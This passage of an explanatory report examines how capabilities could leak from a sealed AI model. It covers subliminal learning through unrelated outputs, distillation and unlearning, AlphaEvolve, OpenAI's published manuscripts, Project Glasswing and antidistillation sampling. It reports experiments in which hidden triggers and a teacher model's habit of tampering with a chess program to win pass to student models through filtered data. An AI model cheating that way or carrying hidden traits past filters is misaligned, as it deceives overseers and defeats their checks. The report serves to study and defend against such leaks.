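*s* ≈ *η J*ᵀ*J d*.

To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the products. This inner product is positive when the changes point broadly the same way:

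*d* · *s* ≈ *η d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*J d* = *η*‖*J d*‖² ≥ 0.

The input *x* affects the product only through *J*, and the product is a square, so it cannot be negative for any *J*. The student's step is therefore either partly in the teacher's direction or perpendicular to it, whether the student trains on chemistry or on lists of numbers. The product is zero only if the teacher's change leaves its scores on the inputs used unchanged. If *d* was itself a gradient step on some loss of the teacher's, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, although the student never saw the task.

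An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, both zero at the start, shows how this can happen. Its score on a hacking question is 3*a* + *b*, and its score on a harmless question is *a* − *b*. Training on the hacking question moves the teacher to *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, which raises its hacking score from 0 to 1 and, as a side effect, its harmless score from 0 to 0.2. The student also starts at zero and copies only the harmless score. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves it to *a* = 0.1 and *b* = −0.1, which raises its hacking score to 0.2, a fifth of the teacher's gain.

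Suppose another student computes its hacking score as *a* + 3*b*. The same imitation step would change that score to −0.2, so copying the harmless answer would make this student worse at hacking. In a neural network the slopes depend on the weights, so two models that start from different weights differ in roughly this way, even if they have the same design.

The proof assumes that both models start from exactly the same weights, that both changes are small, that the student sees all of the teacher's scores, and that training uses plain gradient descent. The result also holds for probabilities and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the extra matrix in the middle of the product can't make the product negative. For a student that sees only sampled words, it holds on average, but a single word can move the student the wrong way, as "influenza" did in the example with the feverish patient.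 The theorem doesn't give the size of the student's gain, and it isn't specific to the trait, since *d* contains everything the teacher learned after the shared starting point.

### Training that takes many steps

Real distillation takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at *θ*₀. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats the theorem as applying only near the shared starting point. It adds that a bigger change in the teacher helps the student at first, because the signal is clearer, but can later reduce the share of the change that the student recovers. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the algebra to many steps and find that a component helpful to the student remains, though other training examples and weight drift interfere with it.

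Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured this drift in a small network that reads handwritten digits, following an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then read 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Across 100 runs, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%.

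At each training step, the researchers compared the student's direction of movement with the direction that would have improved its reading of digits. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.0075. This slight alignment was enough for the student to learn to read digits. When the researchers removed it from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before, so measuring imitation alone would not have revealed the difference.

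Li and colleagues' analysis also bears on filters, because it suggests that meaningless data can teach a student model better than meaningful data. In this setting, random noise works better than real images because it activates every part of the network, whereas structured inputs may miss the parts that the teacher's training changed. The result comes from a small classifier with extra outputs, and language models answering real questions may behave differently.

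### How close a relative has to be

Language model training is more complicated, and researchers disagree about how robust the effect is there. Much of the dispute concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also weakened when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only about 13% of the time without Qwen's usual prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel.

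Blank and colleagues explain both the transfer and its limits with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its internal activity. Instructing the teacher to love cats acts much like adding such a vector, and a student trained on the teacher's output learns a similar one. Part of the vector's effect on number lists is specific to one model, so another model can't pick it up. In their experiments, steering vectors mostly helped predict text from the model they came from. They too found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, and none with plain gradient descent.

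Tang and colleagues found the effect with both in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights. They then varied what the teacher and student had in common. Each student learned from number lists and counted as a success if it favored the target animal more than every control student did.

| What teacher and student shared (Pythia models) | Share of runs that succeeded | Median gain among successes, in percentage points |
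|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore transfer without a shared starting point, but the effect usually shrinks to a few points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' language, so someone copying a model for practical use might see less transfer.

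When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, the preference passed between different models more easily, doing so in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Some of this transfer was ordinary learning, because the teacher gave animal names a higher probability even where it wrote none, and the students learned from those probabilities. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one. The experiment is another reason for a facility to release only text, without the probabilities.

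### Whether skills pass too

These experiments concerned preferences, but states would seal a model because of what it can do. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested two skills, with teacher and student both derived from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The first was deliberately useless, so that the student could not have known it beforehand. The researchers built a tiny neural network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others, and trained the teacher on 50,000 examples until it could predict the outputs. The teacher reached an *R*², the fraction of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain, of 0.92. It then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 general requests, and a filter removed everything containing a digit or a word from the original task. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens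 reached 0.38. A straight-line formula fitted to the same task reaches 0.27, so the student had learned some of the network's real behaviour.

A student trained only on the teacher's written words scored 0.00. It learned the answer format, four whole numbers separated by commas, but none of the skill. A sealed facility that released no probabilities would have leaked nothing useful in this test.

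The second skill was counting how often a letter occurs in a string of a dozen or so words. The original model got this right 27.3% of the time, and the teacher, a fine-tuned version of it, got 97.6%. The teacher then answered 11,000 general requests. The researchers removed any that touched on counting or spelling and trained a student on the written answers alone. The student scored 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%. The researchers raised the student's score to 59.8% by limiting the fine-tuning of both teacher and student to the layers that relate words to one another, but they concede that developers don't normally train this way, so 44.1% is a better guide to practice.

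The difference between the two tests resembles what the s1 experiment suggested about reasoning traces. Text was enough to improve letter counting, which the student could already do badly, but a skill it lacked altogether required the probabilities. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, and another result in the same paper suggests that more data can make up for missing probabilities. A teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the probabilities behind 90,000 of its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million lists, peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. No student answered in French when the name was male.

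The researchers also passed on a readiness to cheat. The teacher tampered with a chess program to win. Students trained on probabilities from its number lists attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

Counting letters is much simpler than breaking into a computer network. None of these experiments shows whether a skill made of many steps would pass through unrelated text, or how the effect changes with model size. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof. They note that a real distillation set would be larger and more varied, and might overlap with the skill, which could strengthen the transfer, but they did not test this.

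Probabilities can also carry factual knowledge. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* reports a 2025 experiment with small networks in which teachers memorised a list of arbitrary pairs. Students trained on a teacher's probabilities for only some of the pairs still learned something about the rest.

### A student that leaves the ability behind

Distillation can also fail to pass on an ability, and some researchers want to use it for that purpose. Unlearning is training that suppresses an ability a model already has, such as knowledge about weapons. A little fine-tuning on the forbidden subject tends to bring the ability back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when a new model learns from the suppressed one.

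Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then suppressed its Korean with standard unlearning methods. They then trained a student of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's probabilities. To measure how much Korean was left in each model, they fine-tuned it on Korean text and tracked how quickly it improved. The suppressed model recovered its Korean quickly, while the student learned it slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. An arithmetic experiment, in which they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, gave similar results, though one of the three unlearning methods worked less well.

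Another student started with the original weights, from before any unlearning. The researchers trained it to match a model that had never learned Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. It still relearned Korean quickly, because its weights retained the ability that its outputs no longer showed.

Lee and colleagues also tried students between these extremes. They shrank the suppressed model's weights by a fraction *α*, added random noise, and repaired the damaged model by distillation. A larger *α* made the student relearn the lost ability more slowly, but the repair took more computation. An *α* of 0.2 made a noticeable difference for Korean, whereas arithmetic needed about 0.55. The method also slowed a 2-billion-weight Google model's relearning of weapons-related knowledge, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by almost five points.

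These results differ from those of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that doesn't show it, because the students start with different weights. A student with the teacher's starting weights moves partly along *d*, the change the teacher underwent from that starting point, and keeps whatever both models had before. The student with the original weights learned to stop using Korean but kept the ability. A student with random weights can learn only what the outputs show. Dubiński and colleagues found the same contrast in letter counting. Nemotron-3-Nano, a student from a different model family, scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, and its control scored 9.3%, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

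Lee and colleagues' teacher no longer displayed the ability, however. A sealed model would still have its dangerous skill, but its users wouldn't ask for it. The skill may show in harmless answers, as OpenAI's cyber study suggests for defensive security work, and an unrelated student can learn it from the content of those answers in the ordinary way. An unrelated student probably can't learn the skill from answers that don't show it at all.

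### Relatives outside the seal

A content filter is therefore weakest against students that share weights with the sealed model. Such students would usually exist, because developers save copies of the weights (checkpoints) throughout training and build several products on one base model. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model under the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which would produce such a model. And if the sealed model was fine-tuned from an open-weight model, anyone could download the original.

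The risk an ancestor poses to the seal depends on when the ability arose. If it came from training after the checkpoint was saved, it is part of *d*, and training the checkpoint on the sealed model's answers on any subject could push it towards that ability, so a stricter filter on the answers might not help. If the ability was already latent in the checkpoint, a stricter filter would not help, because fine-tuning could bring the ability out without the sealed model, as it did with the suppressed Korean.

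Tang and colleagues trained students from many points in Pythia's pre-training. When the teacher came from late in training, transfer was generally stronger in students from later checkpoints. In their experiments with probabilities, a student from step 2,000 of 143,000 learned almost nothing. Late checkpoints are therefore the ones to find first. Results for different model sizes suggest the effect would be weaker in a smaller model that learned from the sealed one but started from its own weights, as Maverick did.

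The developer holds most of the related models, and it may also operate the facility or be one of its approved users. A copier abroad with a different base model would get little through this channel. As with ordinary distillation, re-running the log would reveal nothing. The volume of data could also be small. If each of the 10,000 number lists in Nief and colleagues' experiment took 40 tokens, the total would be 400,000 tokens, less than the imagined hospital with 100 doctors receives in a day. The fragility that Nief and colleagues describe gives limited protection, since someone who wanted the transfer could try several adapter sizes and keep the prompt the same.

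An agreement could extend the seal to the model's ancestors and to everything built on them. The developer would have to hand over its training records so the verifier could work out which related models should exist. But a hidden checkpoint would be as hard to rule out as a hidden copy of the sealed model.

The verifier could also reuse the pre-approval test for cyber skills, with the sealed model's closest known relative as the student instead of the strongest open-weight model. One copy of the relative would train on the sealed model's answers. A second copy would train on the relative's own answers to the same questions, the control that Dubiński and colleagues used for letter counting. A difference between the two copies' scores would show that the sealed model's answers had changed the student's skills, whatever subject the answers covered. The test covers only skills that the verifier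 thinks to check.

Some recent methods look for the signal without relying on what the text means. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that most of the signal sits at a few rare positions, where teachers with different traits would choose different words, and that hiding those positions from the student mostly removes the transfer. But finding them requires knowing which traits to compare. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe warn that a standard audit of training data would miss the signal, but they found a trace of it in how the data change a model's weights.

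*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require knowing the trait. It trains on several data sets from the same teacher and looks for the change in weights that all of them produce, since the hidden trait stays the same while the skills taught vary. The method recovered the animal preferences from Cloud and colleagues' tests and suppressed them with almost no loss in the student's other performance. A dangerous skill may be harder to isolate than an animal preference, because everything else the sealed model learned after the split would also be common to all its answers. The method also needs the student's weights, which a verifier would have for its own test students and for open-weight models, but not for a model that a suspected copier keeps on its own computers.

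## Research results that leave a closed model: AlphaEvolve, OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts and Project Glasswing

Most of the leaks described so far require a student model, so a verifier could at least train one and test it. Research results can be used without a student model. For example, if a sealed model finds a cheaper way to train AI systems, any engineer who reads the result can apply it without acquiring the model's skill at finding such methods.

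### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program, which may be crude, and a function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with edits to the code. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs and scores the new program, stores it in the database and starts again.

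Later rounds favour programs that scored well, though the database also keeps some unusual ones so that the search doesn't get stuck. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. A wrong suggestion does little harm because it gets a low score. The method works only when a computer can score the results, which excludes research that depends on manual experiments.

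The first version of AlphaEvolve used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for many suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Google kept AlphaEvolve in-house at the time and decided which of its results to publish, though neither Gemini model was sealed.

### A faster kernel for training Gemini

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are big tables of numbers. A chip can't hold a whole matrix in its fast memory, so a small program called a kernel cuts the multiplication into tiles. The chip spends too much time moving data if the tile sizes are badly chosen. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the sizes, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one by timing its candidates on real Google chips. It searched using half of the matrix shapes the engineers had collected, and the engineers tested the new rule on the other half.

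The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 19% less time, so this one must have taken up only about 5% of the training time before. The search took days, whereas engineers would have needed several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

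The new rule changes how the chip divides the work but not the arithmetic it performs. A training run still takes the same number of FLOP, so a limit counted in FLOP would be as restrictive as before, although the same chips could finish slightly more runs in a year. Other findings weaken such a limit by reducing the FLOP needed to reach a given ability.

AlphaEvolve also improved the program that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. Novikov and colleagues print this result in full. For each machine, it computes *c*, the share of the free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m*, the same share for memory. The machine's score is

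−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

A machine where the job would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory scores −2.4. A machine where it would take 10% of the free processor capacity and 40% of the free memory scores −4.75, because the job would leave that machine short of memory with processors idle. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The scoring function is seven lines long, so a limit on the volume of outgoing answers would not have stopped it from getting out.

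Novikov and colleagues report the gain from the tiling rule but not its code, so competitors learned that a better rule exists but not what it is. The operators of a sealed model would likewise be the first to benefit from such a finding, and they could use it without releasing anything. A policy on what may leave the facility would have to cover what the operators' own training teams may take from it.

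A verifier reading the log might not have recognised the tiling work as AI research, because the queries would have looked like thousands of requests to improve a short program that picks tile sizes. The verifier would have needed to know that the program was used to train Gemini.

Google has since used AlphaEvolve in designing its next generation of AI chips, according to Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve*, a third-party summary of a later update. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to outside customers.

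### What others rebuilt from the description

Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve's method in enough detail for others to rebuild it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems that followed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a fourth, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Its developers also report that open-weight models gave good results for their cost. However, AlphaEvolve's published scores had already shown what was possible, which makes a search easier.

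This leak came from Google's researchers, who chose to explain their system, and not from anything Gemini wrote. It still matters for a sealed model, because the facility's staff would also publish papers about how they use it. However, AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues ran it with only a small language model, so an outsider who has the published method but a weaker model should expect weaker results.

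### 722 manuscripts from an unnamed model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that it had neither released nor named. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, which may each include a main result, consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of problems solved is well below 722.

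| Material | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722, of which it withdrew three the next day |
| Proofs that a computer can check | for about 42% of the main results |
| The model's reasoning | abridged summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Computation | an average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
| Prompts | none |
| The model's name and weights | neither |

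The proofs that a computer can check are in Lean, a programming language in which each step must follow from the definitions and earlier steps. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that 42% of the main results have formal proofs. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, and readers have to follow the argument themselves for the other 216 or so. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others.

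A Lean proof shows that the formal statement is true, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem and that nobody has already proved it.

The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which many results about the limits of fast algorithms depend, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed either. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's advisory panel of mathematicians, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had confirmed the results. That seems to be a mistake, because the International Business Times Australia article and *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA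 ainda não lançada* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, both say that the panel has not endorsed them.

OpenAI also claimed that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The company's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem used a swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. People can check a proof without the model, but they need access to the model to check how it found the proof. At a sealed facility, the verifier could do this with the log and the re-run described earlier.

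### Theorems and proofs

Most theorems would be safe to release from a sealed model, because using a proved theorem doesn't help anyone prove the next one. The exceptions are theorems that bear on AI itself. Engadget reports that OpenAI's manuscripts include improvements to important computer algorithms. A facility that approved mathematics but forbade AI research would need someone to check whether each such result bears on AI.

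Developers can also train on the proofs, which OpenAI released under an open-source licence. At a guess of 20,000 tokens each, the 722 manuscripts total about 14 million tokens, three times the s1 training set. But they present finished arguments without the failed attempts, and Zhang and colleagues' student models mostly got worse after training on a closed model's answers alone. A copier could try to rebuild the missing reasoning by trace inversion, and the ten summaries would help a little. OpenAI may have released so few because it considered this risk or because they were tedious to prepare.

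OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* is closer to training data, since it gives a Lean proof and an account of the model's thinking for each of its ten results. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the results came from an internal version of Astra and cost less than $2,000 each at the token prices of an existing OpenAI model. Ten examples are too few to teach a student model much, but a facility that published its results in this form every week would produce a useful training set over time.

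The formal statements are useful for reinforcement learning even without the sealed model's proofs. A developer can give its own model a statement in Lean, let the model attempt a proof thousands of times, and have Lean score each attempt. The developer also benefits from knowing that the statement is provable.

A facility could check a proof in Lean internally, then release only the theorem and a certificate that the proof had passed. This would keep the text of the proof from anyone trying to copy the model. Mathematicians would dislike it, because they want to understand why a theorem is true. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had asked companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind their results. Exame reports that the group also called on laboratories to stop testing advanced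 problems on closed models. The group wanted to keep mathematics open to the people who do it, but copiers would also want much of the material it asked companies to publish.

### Project Glasswing: a restricted model with approved users

The closest existing case to a sealed model with approved users is a security programme that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public and instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defence, including testing their own systems by attacking them.

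The partners reach the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. There is no single guarded facility. Anthropic selects the partners and sets the rules without an outside verifier, whereas under a seal an international body would presumably select the partners and set the rules.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious flaws the model reported in those projects and judged 90.6% to be real.

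Different people receive different parts of this output, at different times.

| What leaves | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The model's full answers | the partner that asked | at once |
| Reports on flaws in open-source software | the people who maintain it | without human checking if they ask for that (1,129 of 1,596 flaws by 22 May), otherwise after it |
| Patches (corrections to the software) | for open-source software, everybody | when the maintainers release them |
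| Technical details of a flaw | everybody | 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first |
| Hashes of unpatched flaws | everybody | at once |
| Custom instructions and scanning tools | qualifying customers' security teams | on request |

A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can work back from it to the text, but once the text is public, anybody can confirm that it matches. Anthropic can therefore prove later that it knew of a flaw in April without having revealed it to attackers then.

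An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixes, then use it against anyone who hasn't updated. This is the reason for the 45-day delay. A patch is also a worked example of a mistake and its correction. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects by 22 May. If each report and patch together take 3,000 tokens, these would come to about 4.8 million tokens once all were public, almost exactly the size of the s1 training set. Software maintainers have always published patches, so a developer already has many to train on. Patches resulting from Mythos would mainly add examples of flaws that people had missed.

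The material in the last row of the table resembles the playbooks in the EVOHUNT experiment. Anthropic and its partners built instructions and tools for working with Mythos, and Anthropic now offers them to other security teams to improve the results those teams get from public models. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this material Mythos wrote. If Mythos wrote some of it, part of a restricted model's skill is passing to weaker models with its developer's approval.

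The partners have the most material to learn from because they receive the full answers. Several, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, train their own AI models. Anthropic's contracts presumably forbid them to train on the answers, and doing so would put their reputations at risk, but the contracts don't give Anthropic a way to detect such training.

The volume of legitimate use would also hide copying. Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in free use and set later prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, if partners sent ten tokens of code for every token of reply, the full credits would buy about 270 billion tokens of replies. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude, at a thousand tokens each, would total 151 billion tokens. A volume limit low enough to stop copying on that scale would also have stopped much of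 the defensive work.

The number of users has grown quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the strongest cyber tools. In October it moved the Glasswing partners into a broader programme that offers qualifying security professionals three levels of access. A sealed facility would face the same requests for access, and answers can spread further with each new user.

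Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, objects that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic withholds the details. By 22 May, Anthropic knew of patches for only 97 of the 1,596 disclosed flaws. It says this is because the 90 days had only begun and volunteer maintainers were overloaded, some so badly that they asked for slower reporting. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic cites outside testers who disagree, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. If Schneier is right, a leak from Mythos would matter less, because attackers could get the same skill elsewhere.

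### What a threefold saving does to a limit on training

A finding about how to train AI affects the halt itself, unlike a browser flaw, which affects the people who use that browser. If a sealed model discovers a method that cuts the computation needed for any given level of ability by two-thirds, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a model as capable as one that previously took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table assumes chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

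| To train a model of the same ability | Before the finding | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 87 days | 29 days |
| Chips needed to finish in 87 days | 1,000 | 333 |

If the halt forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a finding that cuts the required computation threefold lets a developer who obeys the limit build what it was meant to prevent. To restore the old level of safety, the states would have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A hidden project would also need only a third of the chips, so inspectors would find it harder to detect. Two independent findings of this size would cut the computation ninefold. MIRI's draft agreement restricts research of this kind for that reason.

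Nothing in AlphaEvolve's published results comes close to a threefold saving. A 1% cut in training time would shorten the 87-day run by about 21 hours. Bringing the time down to a third would take about 109 successive cuts of that size, and the FLOP would still be unchanged. But the 1% cut came from one search on one kernel in 2025, using models that are now old. The transformer is estimated to have saved about sevenfold, so a single idea can save far more. Nobody knows how often a strong model would come up with such an idea.

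### Which findings a facility could keep back

An obvious rule would release patches, medicines and theorems but withhold any finding that makes AI training cheaper. Withholding such a finding defeats its purpose unless it was meant for research inside the facility, whereas a patch must be released to be useful.

Someone has to judge which findings could leak capability, and this is difficult. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a way to translate text, and few readers could have guessed how much else would come of it. Neural networks rely on matrix multiplication, so a better way of doing it could matter to AI even though it looks like pure mathematics. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dated from 1969. Novikov and colleagues published it with their other mathematical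 results.

A human reviewer would need to know how developers train models to sort these cases, and would then know the finding. Under an international agreement the reviewers would probably include experts from rival states, so a facility that submitted a threefold saving for review would be telling its rivals about it. Even reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements would remember what they read, and a finding that fits into a sentence is easy to pass on. A program could do the sorting instead, but the other side would have to trust the program.

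Announcing that a finding exists reveals part of it. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote in September 2026 that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can start a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. If a government announced that its sealed model had found a threefold saving, laboratories elsewhere would look for it with the models they have, which are already quite capable. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said its Muse Spark had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window.

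Nobody can take back a published finding. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, but its repository keeps their version history and the licence lets readers make copies. Withdrawal mainly helps readers who would have relied on a wrong proof. Every laboratory that has read a correct finding about training can keep using it, even after it is withdrawn.

Software flaws are different because delaying publication can solve the problem. Anthropic waits until most people have installed the patch, and by then the details are much less useful to an attacker. No patch exists for a better training method, so the facility would have to keep it secret for as long as the halt lasted, possibly decades, or the states would have to lower the limit before releasing it. With the lower limit in place, the method would make it cheaper to train permitted models, such as those used in medicine, to the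 same level of ability.

### Usefulness against containment

The strictest rule would let nothing useful out. One objection is that states keep a dangerous model because it is useful, so if none of its results may leave, they might as well delete it and not have to guard it. Project Glasswing partly supports this objection. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Keeping those reports sealed would have left the flaws in place for attackers to find.

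The reply doesn't cover the other reasons for keeping a model, such as safety research and the difficulty of proving deletion. A facility that kept a model for those reasons could manage with very few outputs.

When results must be released, the operators can choose the form that outsiders can learn least from. They can release a patch without the exploit that demonstrated the flaw, or a theorem with a certificate in place of the proof. Either choice gives the user less to work with. A maintainer who has no exploit to run may doubt that the flaw is real, especially since careless AI-generated reports already overwhelm many projects.

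A halt would also change how urgent the work is. Anthropic wants defenders to have Mythos quickly because it expects many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards. If a halt stopped those companies from training such models, defenders would have more time, and the operators of a sealed model could release patches slowly, to few users, after careful review. But if a rival state already has a copy of a similar model or is training one in secret, defenders would need the sealed model's help as quickly as they do now.

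## Altering answers so that they teach less: anti-distillation sampling

The operators of a sealed model can decide which answers to release, but a student model can still learn from any answer they release. Several research groups have tried to reduce how much a student learns by changing how the original model picks its words, while keeping the text about as useful to people. They designed these methods for commercial services. A sealed facility could also use restrictions that no commercial service could impose on its customers.

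### Choosing words that teach badly

At most points in a text, several next words would do. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, shift the choice toward words that would make a student worse if it trained on them. The provider doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in, called the proxy student, and a test of the ability it wants to protect. The proxy's loss on that test, ℓ, rises as the proxy gets worse. For each candidate word *w*, the provider estimates Δ(*w*), the amount by which ℓ would rise if the proxy took one training step on *w*. Normally the model draws *w* with probability *p*(*w*). At a temperature of 1, the altered rule draws it with probability

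*p*′(*w*) = *p*(*w*) exp(*λ* Δ(*w*)) / *Z*,

where *λ* sets the strength of the defence and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one.

Computing Δ directly would take a training step and a complete test for every word in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. For a small step, Δ(*w*) is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, that of ℓ and that of the log-probability the proxy gives to *w*. An inner product is the same in either order. So the provider doesn't have to train on *w* and then check the test. It can move the proxy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the test, and check whether *w* becomes more likely:

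Δ(*w*) ≈ (ln *q*₊(*w*) − ln *q*₋(*w*)) / 2*ε*.

Here *q*₊ is the probability from a copy of the proxy moved a distance *ε* toward doing worse, and *q*₋ is the probability from a copy moved the same distance toward doing better. The provider makes the two copies once, then runs both for every word it generates. In the experiments the proxy was about half the teacher's size, so the defence doubled the computation. A smaller proxy would add less.

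Suppose a teacher model solving an arithmetic problem has written "Each box holds 12 pencils and there are 3 boxes, so", and only three words can follow. If *λ*/2*ε* is 2, the rule multiplies each word's probability by (*q*₊/*q*₋)² and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The numbers are invented.

| Next word | Teacher, *p* | Better proxy, *q*₋ | Worse proxy, *q*₊ | Factor | Altered probability, *p*′ |
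|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiply | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| we | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.45 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.44 | 0.15 |

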